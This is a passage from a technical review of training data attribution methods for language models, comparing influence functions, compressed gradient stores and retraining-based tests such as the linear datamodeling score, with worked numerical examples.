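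The covariance is taken over random parameters θ near the trained ones. Suppose that in three versions of the model the loss on z is 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and the loss on the query is 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3. The sample covariance is 0.06 and the BIF is −0.06, so extra weight on z should lower the query's loss. If the loss is close to quadratic around the trained parameters, the BIF approximately equals the ordinary damped score. Otherwise, the BIF also includes higher-order effects that the ordinary score leaves out.

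To produce the different versions, the program keeps training the model with added random noise and a pull back towards the original parameters. After each step, it runs every candidate and every query through the model and records the losses. The BIF needs only batch gradients for the training steps and forward passes for the losses, so it also avoids per-example gradients. It works for any type of layer and can give a separate score for every pair of tokens. It does not assume that training has finished, so *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) could use it to study how influence changes during training.

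With 2,000 versions of the model, the BIF takes 2,000 forward passes per candidate sequence. EK-FAC takes one forward and one backward pass, equivalent to about three forward passes. Searching 10 million sequences with the BIF would take 20 billion forward passes, roughly 700 times as much computation as computing the gradients for EK-FAC.

The comparison favours the BIF when there are few candidates and the model is large. Kreer and colleagues scored 400 training sequences for 18 queries on the Pythia language models. On the largest models they tested, the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC. Most of EK-FAC's time went into fitting the curvature on a million texts, and the fitted curvature for the 2.8-billion-parameter model took up 41 GiB on disk. They had to run EK-FAC in a memory-saving mode that moves some of the work to the CPU, so better hardware might narrow the gap. On an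 image network with 2 million parameters, EK-FAC was about five times faster.

Kreer and colleagues also tested accuracy with the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the effects that a method predicts for subsets of the training data and the effects measured by retraining. On the image network, the BIF and EK-FAC were about equally accurate. On a language model with 14 million parameters, the BIF scored 0.110, below both EK-FAC (0.221) and inner products of gradients (0.198), which ignore curvature. That was the BIF's best score from a wide search over its settings, including the strength of the pull towards the original parameters, and nobody yet has a reliable way to choose those settings for language models. The BIF's speed on large models is therefore not yet a good reason to prefer it to EK-FAC, since it was less accurate in the only retraining test on a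 language model, and that model was very small.

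## Compressing and storing gradients for repeated queries

One scan of the training data with EK-FAC can serve hundreds of queries, but all of them must be chosen before the scan starts. Answering a new query afterwards requires running every training sequence forwards and backwards through the model again. A *gradient store* avoids this by keeping a compressed copy of each training example's gradient on disk, so a later query needs only its own gradient and a pass over the saved file.

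Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, using Llama 3 8B and a billion tokens of web text. Their throughput figures imply that building the store took about 60 hours on one A100 GPU. A pass over it took 1.4 hours for four queries and 1.8 hours for 256, probably because reading the disk takes the same time either way. They estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours for the 256 queries.

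That estimate exaggerates the gap, because their EK-FAC program handled four queries at a time and would have to repeat the scan 64 times for 256 queries. If all 256 shared one scan, as the compressed queries of Grosse and colleagues might allow, it would take about 180 hours. The store would still have an advantage for later queries, because EK-FAC would need another 180 hours to answer even one more.

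### TRAK

The best-known early method of this kind is TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel), introduced by Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023). It treats a trained network as if it were a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Statisticians have had a formula for the effect of removing one example from such a model since 1981.

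Let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct answer on example z, and let f(z, θ) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The loss, −ln p, then equals ln(1 + e^(−f)), which is also the loss of a logistic regression. Near the trained parameters θ₀, f is approximately linear in θ:

f(z, θ) ≈ f(z, θ₀) + ∇f(z, θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

So the network behaves roughly like a logistic regression whose inputs, for example z, are the entries of the gradient ∇f(z, θ₀). This regression has as many inputs as the network has parameters. TRAK shrinks it by multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix, which leaves a vector φ of k numbers, typically a few thousand. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ, with one row per training example. The score of training example i for a query q is

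φ_qᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

The factor 1 − pᵢ gives less weight to examples that the model confidently gets right. It is also the rate at which the loss falls as f rises, so φᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the negative of the projected loss gradient. ΦᵀΦ replaces the curvature matrix, so the formula is an influence function computed on the short vectors, as Park and colleagues point out.

Park and colleagues dropped two other terms from the original 1981 formula because one made no difference in their tests and the other made the scores worse. The inverse matrix was essential. Without it, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) fell from 0.499 to 0.056 on a task of telling cats from dogs.

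TRAK then averages over several models, each trained on a different random half of the data. Averaging reduces the effect of random seeds, which can make models trained on the same data behave differently in ways no training example can explain. On the cat and dog task, the LDS rose from 0.096 with one model to about 0.5 with 100. Some of the models can be checkpoints from the same run. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five runs scored 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs. An optional last step sets the smallest scores to zero, which helped only on tasks with many classes.

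On a question-answering task with BERT, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.416 with ten models and about 11 hours of GPU time. Datamodels, a method that fits the scores directly to the results of retraining, reached 0.344 with 20,000 models and about 2,900 hours. Even ten training runs are impractical for a large language model, and an average over ten models describes the training recipe better than it describes the one model that produced the unwanted output. Gradient stores built for language models since then generally use a single trained model.

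The projection also takes a lot of memory and computation. For a network with 300 million weights and k = 1,024, the random matrix would take up more than 1 TB. Instead of storing it, TRAK uses a custom GPU program that generates each random number when needed and then discards it, which was over 200 times faster than generating the matrix in blocks. The numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, so the program can reproduce the same matrix later for a query's gradient, which must go through the same projection as the training gradients. This doesn't remove the arithmetic of projecting to 4,096 numbers, which takes 4,096 multiplications per parameter, while computing the gradient of a 512-token text takes about 1,500.

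### What a random projection preserves

The gradients (3, 4) and (0, −1) have an inner product of −4. Projecting both onto the direction (1, 1) gives 7 and −1, whose product is −7. Projecting them onto (1, −1) gives −1 and 1, whose product is −1. The two products average to −4, so the estimate is right on average, and using more directions makes it more precise. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that a number of directions proportional to the logarithm of the number of vectors is enough to preserve all the distances between them to within a chosen percentage.

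The error in the estimated inner product depends on the lengths of the two gradients, not on the size of the inner product. With 4,096 directions, the error is typically about 1.6% of the product of the lengths. If two gradients are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of 1% of the product of their lengths, the typical error is larger than the inner product.

Influence scores raise a further problem because they weight the inner product by the inverse of the curvature. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025), in *GraSS*, note that the lemma does not fully justify projecting in this case. Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures 1 and 0.01, and that the query and the training example both have the gradient (1, 1):

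| | Plain inner product | Weighted by inverse curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | 1/1 + 1/0.01 = 101 |
| Projected onto (1, 1) | 4 | 4/1.01 = 3.96 |
| Projected onto (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the projections | 2 | 1.98 |

The plain inner product is right on average, but the weighted one is about 50 times too small. Each projected number mixes the flat direction with the steep one, and the steep one dominates the mixture's curvature. The formula therefore divides everything by about 1 and loses the large contribution from the flat direction.

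Damping makes this loss less serious. Choe and colleagues show that if the curvature matrix matches the average squared gradients, every direction contributes about equally to a typical undamped score, and damping multiplies each contribution by c/(c + λ), where c is the curvature in that direction. In the example, a typical gradient has components of about 1 and 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the steep direction keeps 91% of its contribution and the flat one only 9%, so dropping the flat direction would change the damped score little. This argument supports keeping the steepest directions more than choosing directions at random, and it doesn't apply to an unusual example whose gradient lies mostly in flat directions.

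In TRAK, increasing the projection dimension k raised the LDS up to a point and then lowered it. Park and colleagues suspect that projecting to fewer dimensions acts as regularisation. The matrix ΦᵀΦ also becomes harder to estimate as k grows, and once k exceeds the number of training examples, the matrix cannot be inverted without damping.

### LoGra

Choe and colleagues developed LoGra, which projects a gradient without first computing it. For one text, a linear layer's gradient is the sum of gₜxₜᵀ over its tokens, with x for inputs and g for output gradients as before. LoGra uses one small random matrix P for the inputs and another, R, for the output gradients:

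R(Σₜ gₜxₜᵀ)Pᵀ = Σₜ (Rgₜ)(Pxₜ)ᵀ

The program shortens the two vectors before multiplying them. In the two-token example from ghost clipping, the inputs were (1, 2) and (0, 1), the output gradients were (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the full gradient had rows (1, 3) and (0, 1). If P is the single row (1, 1) and R is the single row (1, −1), then P shortens the inputs to 3 and 1, and R shortens the output gradients to 1 and 0. Multiplying each token's shortened pair and adding the products gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, the same result as projecting the full gradient.

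For the layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, shortening both vectors to 64 numbers yields a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 numbers. The two random matrices have 0.66 million entries between them, whereas an unstructured projection to the same size would need 69 billion. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Choe and colleagues estimate that the random matrices take up 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for an unstructured projection.

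The structure makes the projection somewhat less accurate. For a gradient from a single token, an unstructured projection to 4,096 numbers estimates the squared length with a typical error of 2%, while the product of two 64-number projections has an error of about 25%. In return, LoGra can use far more numbers per example than TRAK.

A PyTorch user can implement LoGra by adding three small layers alongside each linear layer. The outer two hold P and R, and the middle one starts at zero, so the model's outputs do not change. The per-example gradient of the middle layer is exactly the projected gradient. The program then computes the curvature matrix of these short vectors directly, without K-FAC's independence assumption.

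In retraining tests on small models, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly better than plain inner products. Choe and colleagues tried replacing the random directions with those of highest curvature according to K-FAC. This helped on two image datasets but hurt on GPT-2, so they kept random directions for language models. With Llama 3, the raw scores often favoured unusual texts with very large gradients, so they had to divide each score by a measure of the text's influence on itself.

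Storage was the bottleneck. The stored gradients for a billion tokens took up 3.5 TB, nearly 900 times as much as the text. At that rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion pretraining tokens would need about 52 PB.

### Inner products during training

Private training software already had a way to get inner products without forming or storing gradients. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, adapted ghost clipping, which computes the inner product of a gradient with itself, to two different examples. They call the result the *ghost dot product*. With unprimed letters for the training example and primed letters for the query, the inner product for one layer is

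Σₛₜ (gₛ · g′ₜ)(xₛ · x′ₜ)

Suppose the query has a single token with input (1, 1) and output gradient (1, 0). For this query and the two-token example above, the sum is 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4, which equals the inner product of the full gradients.

Wang and colleagues add the query to each training batch. One backward pass provides the output gradients of every example, which the program uses to compute the inner product of each training example's gradient with the query's gradient. It then reuses the saved values to compute the ordinary update without the query, much as book-keeping does in private training. Each inner product, multiplied by the learning rate, estimates how much that example's part of the update lowered the query's loss. The example's score is the sum of these estimates over the whole run.

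In-Run Data Shapley is named after the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint result among contributors by averaging what each one adds to every possible group of the others. For a single small training step, the effect of a group of examples is nearly the sum of their separate effects, so each example's average is close to its own separate effect. On GPT-2, this approximation was usually within 10% of the true change in loss. A second-order version, which also accounts for overlap between examples in the same batch, came within 4% but took about twice as long as ordinary training. The simpler version took hardly longer than ordinary training and was over 30 times faster than computing each gradient separately.

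Wang and colleagues used the second-order scores to clean 10 billion tokens of the Pile. About 16% of the texts appeared to harm training, and a model trained without them reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

The method requires the queries before training starts, which is a serious drawback for investigating a finished model. Someone who saved checkpoints can approximate the scores later, but must compute the gradients again. The scores also measure only the immediate effect of each step, so they miss whether later training reinforced or erased it. The formula assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, which most language models are trained with, rescales each parameter's update by an amount that itself depends on the gradient, so the examples' effects are no longer additive. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) approximates the rescaling as linear, which turns the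 score back into an inner product.

### TrackStar, GraSS and LoRIF

Later gradient stores differ mainly in what they discard. According to *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), TrackStar, a system for tracing facts to pretraining data, uses the same two-sided random projection as LoGra. It therefore discards the same part of each gradient. It also corrects for curvature one layer at a time.

GraSS randomly discards most of the gradient's entries and adds each remaining one, with a random sign, to one slot of a short vector. Each entry is used only once, so the amount of computation does not grow with the length of the vector, as it does in an ordinary projection. For linear layers, a variant selects a random subset of the inputs and outputs and never computes the rest of the gradient. Hu and colleagues report that this variant compressed gradients of Llama 3.1 8B up to 165% faster than LoGra.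 The approach relies on influence being spread over many parameters, because the random subset can entirely miss an effect that depends on a few weights.

LoRIF uses a larger projection but stores only a rank-one approximation of it. For example, if LoGra's projection of one layer's gradient is a 256 × 256 matrix, it contains 65,536 numbers. LoRIF approximates that matrix by the outer product of two vectors of 256 numbers each, so it stores 512 numbers. This works because the gradients of different tokens in a text tend to point in similar directions. The approximation is probably less accurate for a text whose parts have unrelated gradients.

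A large projection also makes the curvature matrix unmanageable, since a gradient projected to 65,536 numbers needs a matrix with 4.3 billion entries for each layer. LoRIF finds the few hundred or few thousand directions with the most curvature and sets the curvature in all other directions to the damping constant.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on the smallest GPT-2 with 487 queries:

| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for all queries |
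|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, no store | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoGra, large store | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF, large store | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra, medium store | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, medium store | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |

For a given amount of storage, a larger projection with one pattern per gradient worked better than a smaller projection with several. Smaller files also make queries faster. LoGra, which had a large store, spent 96% of its query time reading gradients from disk.

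Li and colleagues also built a store covering 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The store took up 1.3 TiB, and running 1,000 queries took 14 minutes. One extra training step on the top-ranked examples raised the probability of the query's text by 0.39%, compared with 0.18% for LoGra, which used a larger store. To make building the store feasible, they truncated long texts, so nothing after the cutoff can receive credit.

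### One bit per number

All these stores keep each number in 16 bits or more. In September 2026, Heo and colleagues reduced this to one bit, which leaves room for about 16 times as many numbers in the same space. Their method, EOGP, builds on an EK-FAC fit and has four steps:

1. Express each training gradient in EK-FAC's directions and divide each component by the square root of its curvature plus λ. The query's gradient later gets the same treatment, so the two divisions together supply the full inverse curvature, and the influence score becomes a plain inner product.
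2. In each layer, keep only the 262,144 directions with the highest curvature.
3. Find the combinations of these directions along which real training gradients vary most, using a sample of 10,000 examples, and keep the top 2,048. This step corrects for correlations between directions, which EK-FAC ignores.
4. Store only the sign of each of the 2,048 numbers, plus their average size.

Suppose a layer's four final numbers are 0.9, −1.1, 0.6 and −1.4. The store keeps their signs, +, −, + and −, and their average size, 1.0. The query's numbers stay in full precision. If they are 1, 0.5, −1 and 2, the exact inner product is −3.05 and the estimate from the stored values is −2.5.

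Heo and colleagues prove that steps 1 and 3, if carried out exactly on the full gradients, would give the best possible linear compression to a fixed number of values when future queries are unknown. "Best" means the smallest worst-case error over all queries of a given size, averaged over the training examples. The proof does not cover rounding to signs, which is supported only by experiments. On GPT-2, scores from the signs had a correlation of about 0.9 with scores from the unrounded numbers. The same rounding made scores from some other stores much less accurate, with a correlation of −0.36 for LoGra's steepest directions at 96 KB per example. Rounding to signs replaces the sizes of all the numbers with their average, which may do less damage after step 1 because that step makes the sizes more equal.

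The strongest evidence comes from retraining GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. With 96 KB per example, one-bit projection predicted the results of retraining on 100 random halves of the data better than LoGra, GraSS or LoRIF did with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, it nearly matched uncompressed K-FAC, which uses 162 MB per example. Heo and colleagues also removed the top-ranked 50 to 300 passages and retrained the model five times for each number removed. Removing the passages chosen by one-bit projection worsened the model's predictions more than removing those chosen by the other stores.

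Retraining larger models takes too much compute, so Heo and colleagues measured how closely each store reproduced EK-FAC's ranking of 1,000 fine-tuning examples. They used versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Among stores of the same size, one-bit projection came closest to EK-FAC's ranking. With less than 16 KB per example, it remained competitive with stores that used over 100 times as much space.

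To justify measuring agreement with EK-FAC, they returned to GPT-2 and compared 28 combinations of method and storage size. Combinations that agreed more closely with EK-FAC also tended to predict the results of retraining better. The rank correlation with the LDS was 0.95 for agreement on the top 20 examples and 0.84 for agreement on the whole ranking.

These correlations support using EK-FAC as the yardstick for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, but they don't show that EK-FAC predicts retraining for a model 250 times larger. If it doesn't, a method that matches its ranking will have the same errors. Scoring methods by their agreement with EK-FAC also penalises any improvement on it, and could favour a method built from EK-FAC's own directions. Heo and colleagues checked for this bias on the 7-billion-parameter model by giving LoGra and GraSS the same first step as one-bit projection,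 which still did much better. LoGra and GraSS generally did worse with that step than with their usual curvature correction after the projection, even though the lemma about random projections seems to favour correcting first.

The pool of 1,000 candidates is another limitation. The top 20 make up 2% of that pool, but an investigator who wants the top 20 of a million examples is looking for the top 0.002%, where small errors matter more.

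### The bill for a million examples

The 32-billion-parameter model has 448 linear layers. Each stores 2,048 signs, which take up 256 bytes, and a two-byte average, so one example needs 448 × 258 = 115,584 bytes. For a million examples:

| Item | Size or time |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed gradients, 62.4 GB each | 62 PB |
| One-bit store | 116 GB |
| Matrices for step 3, shared by all examples | 481 GB |
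| Computing and storing the gradients on one Nvidia B200 GPU | 69 hours |
| Fitting the shared matrices | 18 minutes |

The store fits on a laptop, but the matrices needed to use it are four times as large, and EK-FAC's eigenvectors take up more space. Keeping only 256 signs per layer would shrink the store to 15 GB and the shared matrices to 60 GB, but would reduce accuracy somewhat. The 69-hour figure is based on texts of about 500 tokens and excludes the time needed to fit EK-FAC.

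Answering queries is fast once the store is built. Heo and colleagues processed 100 queries against 1,000 stored examples in 60 seconds. Most of that time probably went into loading the shared matrices, which would take no longer with a larger store.

Compression makes the gradients practical to store, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to calculate them in the first pass. For the roughly 2 billion texts in a trillion-token corpus, the one-bit store would take 231 TB, which a large company could easily afford, but building it would take about 137,000 GPU-hours. The gradients are also specific to one set of parameters, so a developer who trains the model further has to build a new store.

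### Scoring with a smaller model

Calculating the scores on a smaller model trained on the same data takes less compute. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this with TRAK on image classifiers. They calculated scores from small networks and checked how well these predicted the largest network's behaviour after retraining. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with networks 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only for networks more than 1,000 times smaller.

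A score of 0.21 leaves little accuracy to lose, which makes the small loss less impressive. Khaddaj and colleagues caution that better attribution methods might depend more on model size. They did not test attribution on language models, but they trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets and found that the datasets that helped a 760-million-parameter model generally helped smaller ones too. The agreement was weaker for the smallest models on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests.

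Choosing between whole datasets is also much easier than finding the few texts behind one answer. A search with a small model may find the wrong texts for behaviours that appear only in large models. When Grosse and colleagues used their smallest model for the shutdown query, the texts they found shared little more than phrases with the query.

Using a smaller model can also save less time than the difference in size suggests. Heo and colleagues report that building a one-bit store of a million examples takes 16 hours for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 69 hours for the 32-billion-parameter version, so a model 32 times smaller saves only about three-quarters of the time.

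## Testing attribution scores against retraining

The most direct way to check an attribution score is to change the training data, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. This takes far too much computation for a large language model, so researchers test attribution methods on small models or short fine-tuning runs. Each of these tests can miss certain errors.

### Removing one example

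*Leave-one-out retraining* removes one training example, retrains the model and compares the change in the query's loss with the predicted change. It takes at least one training run for every example tested.

One run per example is rarely enough, because the starting parameters and the order of the data vary between runs, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Suppose the query's loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, and removing an example raises the loss by 0.001 on average. Measuring that increase with a standard error of 0.0005 takes about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it.

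Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues measured this problem in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), using a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The correlation between predictions and retraining results was close to zero for single runs, but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of runs. They conclude that the leave-one-out test is "not broken, just noisy". Noise may therefore explain part of the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found when they retrained from scratch. A language model would need far more runs, because one example usually has a much smaller effect in a corpus of billions of tokens than in a small dataset.

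Leave-one-out retraining also misses effects that several examples share. If a document appears twice in the data, removing just one copy may barely change the model, even if removing both would change it a lot.

### What a score should predict when training is random

A model might have a single parameter that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training example's target in turn. The target is 2 for example a and 8 for example b. If a comes first, the parameter goes from 0 to 1 and then to 4.5. If b comes first, it goes from 0 to 4 and then to 3. Without a, it ends at 4. Including a therefore raises the result by 0.5 if a comes first and lowers it by 1 if b comes first.

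Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that this leaves two questions. A developer choosing data for the next model wants to know the average effect over many runs, which here is −0.25. No method can then predict the differences between runs, because the data do not cause them. Someone investigating a particular model wants to know the effect of *a* in the run that produced it. That question has an exact answer if the retraining uses the same starting parameters and data order.

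Shuffling the data also changes the scores. *f-INE* (2025) reports large changes for influence functions, TRAK and TracIn, an older method that adds up inner products of gradients during training. In one test, the same example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came late.

An example can also affect a model without changing its average loss across training runs. Suppose the loss on a query is 1.0 in every run that includes the example, but 0.5 in half the runs without it and 1.5 in the others. The average is the same, but including the example makes the loss predictable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of a handwritten-digit dataset by how much they changed the average and by how much they changed the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 11% of their subsets, about what would be expected by chance.

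### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once has a larger effect, which is easier to measure. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), the most common test in recent papers, uses this:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, for example 100 subsets that each contain half the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset, preferably several times, and average the query's loss over the runs.
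3. Predict each subset's effect by adding up the attribution scores of its examples.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects, and average it over many queries.

Suppose a method predicts that examples a, b and c lower the query's loss by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and that d raises it by 0.2. A test with four subsets might give:

| Subset | Predicted reduction | Predicted rank | Measured loss | Measured rank |
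|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.7 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| a, c | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| b, d | 0.1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2 |
| c, d | −0.1 | 4 | 1.9 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. For n subsets, the rank correlation is 1 minus six times this sum divided by n(n² − 1), so the LDS is

1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8

The LDS depends only on how the effects are ranked, so multiplying every attribution score by 100 would leave it unchanged. It therefore doesn't show whether the predicted effects have the right size. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the effects predicted by TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude.

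Noise limits the LDS a method can reach. If chance differences between runs are as large as the real differences between subsets, even perfect attribution scores reach an LDS of only about 0.7. An LDS of 0.3 may therefore be better than it looks, and results from different papers are hard to compare. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that the LDS also tests only the average effect.

For someone looking for the few examples behind a behaviour, a more serious problem is that a method can have a high LDS despite a large error on a single example. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, and each raises or lowers the query's loss by one unit, except for one that changes it by ten. That example accounts for about 1% of the variation in loss between models trained on random halves of the data. A method that scored it zero and got all the others right would still have an LDS of about 0.995.

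### Which approximation loses the most accuracy

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) used the LDS to measure how much each step from the exact Hessian to K-FAC reduces attribution accuracy. This required tiny networks, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. For each setting, the researchers drew 100 random halves of the data and trained 50 times on each half, which took 5,000 runs per setting.

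They applied the approximations one at a time and measured two things. The matrix error is how far the approximate inverse is from undoing the true Hessian, measured on training gradients. The other measure is the LDS. The table shows each step's share of the total increase in matrix error and of the total drop in LDS, for a network with eight layers of 16 units:

| Step | Error, 10 passes | LDS drop, 10 passes | Error, 1,000 passes | LDS drop, 1,000 passes |
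|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton matrix | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Treating layers separately | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Replacing each layer's block with EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| Dropping the eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The negative number means that the step slightly improved the LDS.

Better approximations generally gave better attribution scores. Dropping the eigenvalue correction was the largest source of matrix error in nearly every setting, accounting for 35 to 70% of the total. Hong and colleagues say this step also caused most of the lost accuracy, but in their tables it accounts for only 18 to 46% of the LDS drop.

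A small matrix error can lower LDS more than a large one. After ten passes over the data, switching to the Gauss–Newton matrix caused only 4% of the matrix error but 72% of the drop in LDS. The part of the Hessian that this step discards is large early in training, when the outputs are far from their targets. After 1,000 passes, this part hardly mattered, and treating the layers separately lowered LDS the most.

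These results may not carry over to language models. The networks had no attention layers, and the researchers omitted damping to avoid obscuring the differences between methods.

### Following the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes how each example affected the training run, whereas influence functions use only the finished model. MAGIC gives every training example a weight of 1 and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the query's loss.

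In the one-parameter model, suppose a comes first and has weight w. The parameter moves from 0 to w, then halfway from there to 8, ending at 4 + 0.5w. This final value changes with w at a rate of 0.5, which is exactly how much it falls when w drops from 1 to 0.

For a neural network, the program works backwards from the last training step. At each step, it computes how the final result depends on the parameters before that step, and how much each example in the batch contributed. This requires the training state at every step, in reverse order. Saving them all would take too much storage, so the program saves some and recomputes the rest. One query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

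Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, compared MAGIC with cheaper methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, chose 50 queries and retrained the model 400 times:

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

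SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. The EK-FAC result is lower than the 0.394 in the *LoRIF* comparison, even though both tests used GPT-2, so the scores depend on the details of the test.

Ilyas and Engstrom got similar results for MAGIC. When they removed random sets of 1% of the data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning the language model Gemma 2B, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

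The retraining runs kept the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed. This favours MAGIC, because EK-FAC cannot account for the order. EK-FAC also estimates the proximal Bregman response function, which differs from the effect of retraining. MAGIC's results still show that removing small amounts of training data has predictable effects, so the low LDS of the other methods does not mean that the effects of training data are inherently unpredictable.

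MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data are removed, and the drop is clear once 20% of the data are gone. This happens because MAGIC assumes that the effect of changing an example's weight is proportional to the size of the change. It also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to changes in the data. Ilyas and Engstrom often achieve this by first training for a few hundred steps, but MAGIC then cannot measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

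The main obstacle to using MAGIC is that its computation grows with every query, and 50 queries take as much as 150 to 250 training runs. For a single query about an image classifier, however, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, while EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long. MAGIC also has to retrace the whole training run, so someone who has only a model's final weights can use it for their own fine-tuning but not for the original pretraining.

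### Removing the top-ranked examples

The LDS tests random subsets, but an investigator mostly cares about the top-ranked examples. A more relevant test is to remove them, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour weakens. This takes one training run without the top-ranked examples and at least one without a control group of the same size, because removing any data may do some harm.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues ran this test on 15 grammatical patterns in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), using five language models with 67 million parameters and about 2.4 million training sentences. For each pattern, they ranked the sentences with EK-FAC, set aside those that contained the pattern itself, and removed the top 60,000 of the rest. They then retrained from scratch with the same starting parameters and data order. As controls, they instead removed either random sentences of the same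 length and similar word frequency or the best matches from BM25, a standard keyword search.

Removing the influential sentences hurt accuracy on the pattern more than removing the random ones did, for every pattern and every model. The average extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the keyword matches also did less harm than removing the influential sentences. After the influential sentences were removed, accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on the pattern itself but only 0.3 points on the others.

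For five patterns, Dai and colleagues could also remove 60,000 sentences that did contain the pattern. This too did less harm than removing the influential ones. The model may have learned the pattern from the remaining examples, but the result shows that a sentence can matter for a pattern it doesn't contain.

This is strong evidence that EK-FAC finds influential groups of sentences in small models. It doesn't show that every sentence in a group mattered, that the sentences were ranked in the right order, or that no important sentences were ranked lower. The comparison took roughly 250 training runs, which is feasible only for models of this size.

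Researchers can run a single comparison on larger models. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity, and scored every token with MAGIC. When they removed the top 10% of tokens and retrained, the loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. A test of this kind failed when Luo and colleagues removed the fine-tuning examples that EK-FAC had linked to abstention.

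### Filtering out or planting known data

Another approach checks whether the attribution method can find training data whose effect is already known. In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger and colleagues did this for four grammatical patterns and for facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences that contained the pattern or fact. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so the removed sentences must have caused the difference.

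They then ranked about 5 million training sentences for each query and counted how many of the top ten had the relevant property. Each query compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "the boy hurt himself" and "the boy hurt herself", and the ranking used the difference between the two influence scores.

For the largest models, up to 86% of the top ten had the pattern for sentences like "there are few cars" (but not "there are all cars"). The figure was at most 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both things the fact connects.

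The BM25 keyword search scored 100% on reflexive pronouns. This is probably because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, so the search matches on that word, and nearly any sentence with "himself" contains the pattern. BM25 did about as well as the best influence method on one other pattern and worse on everything else. Among the influence methods, K-FAC was the most consistent, coming first on all four patterns and close behind TrackStar on facts, while inner products of gradients without curvature correction did worst.

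A sentence without the property may still be a correct result. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy", and Dai and colleagues showed that such indirect evidence can matter a great deal. For facts, most of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things, and some of these were probably errors. Short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked highly, which Sindlinger and colleagues blame on their own scaling of all gradients to the same length.

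Isolating a fact by filtering the training data is also hard. The model trained on Wikipedia got about 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in its data right. The matching model, trained without the relevant sentences, still got about 400 of those 660 right. It may have learned them from related facts or guessed from general patterns.

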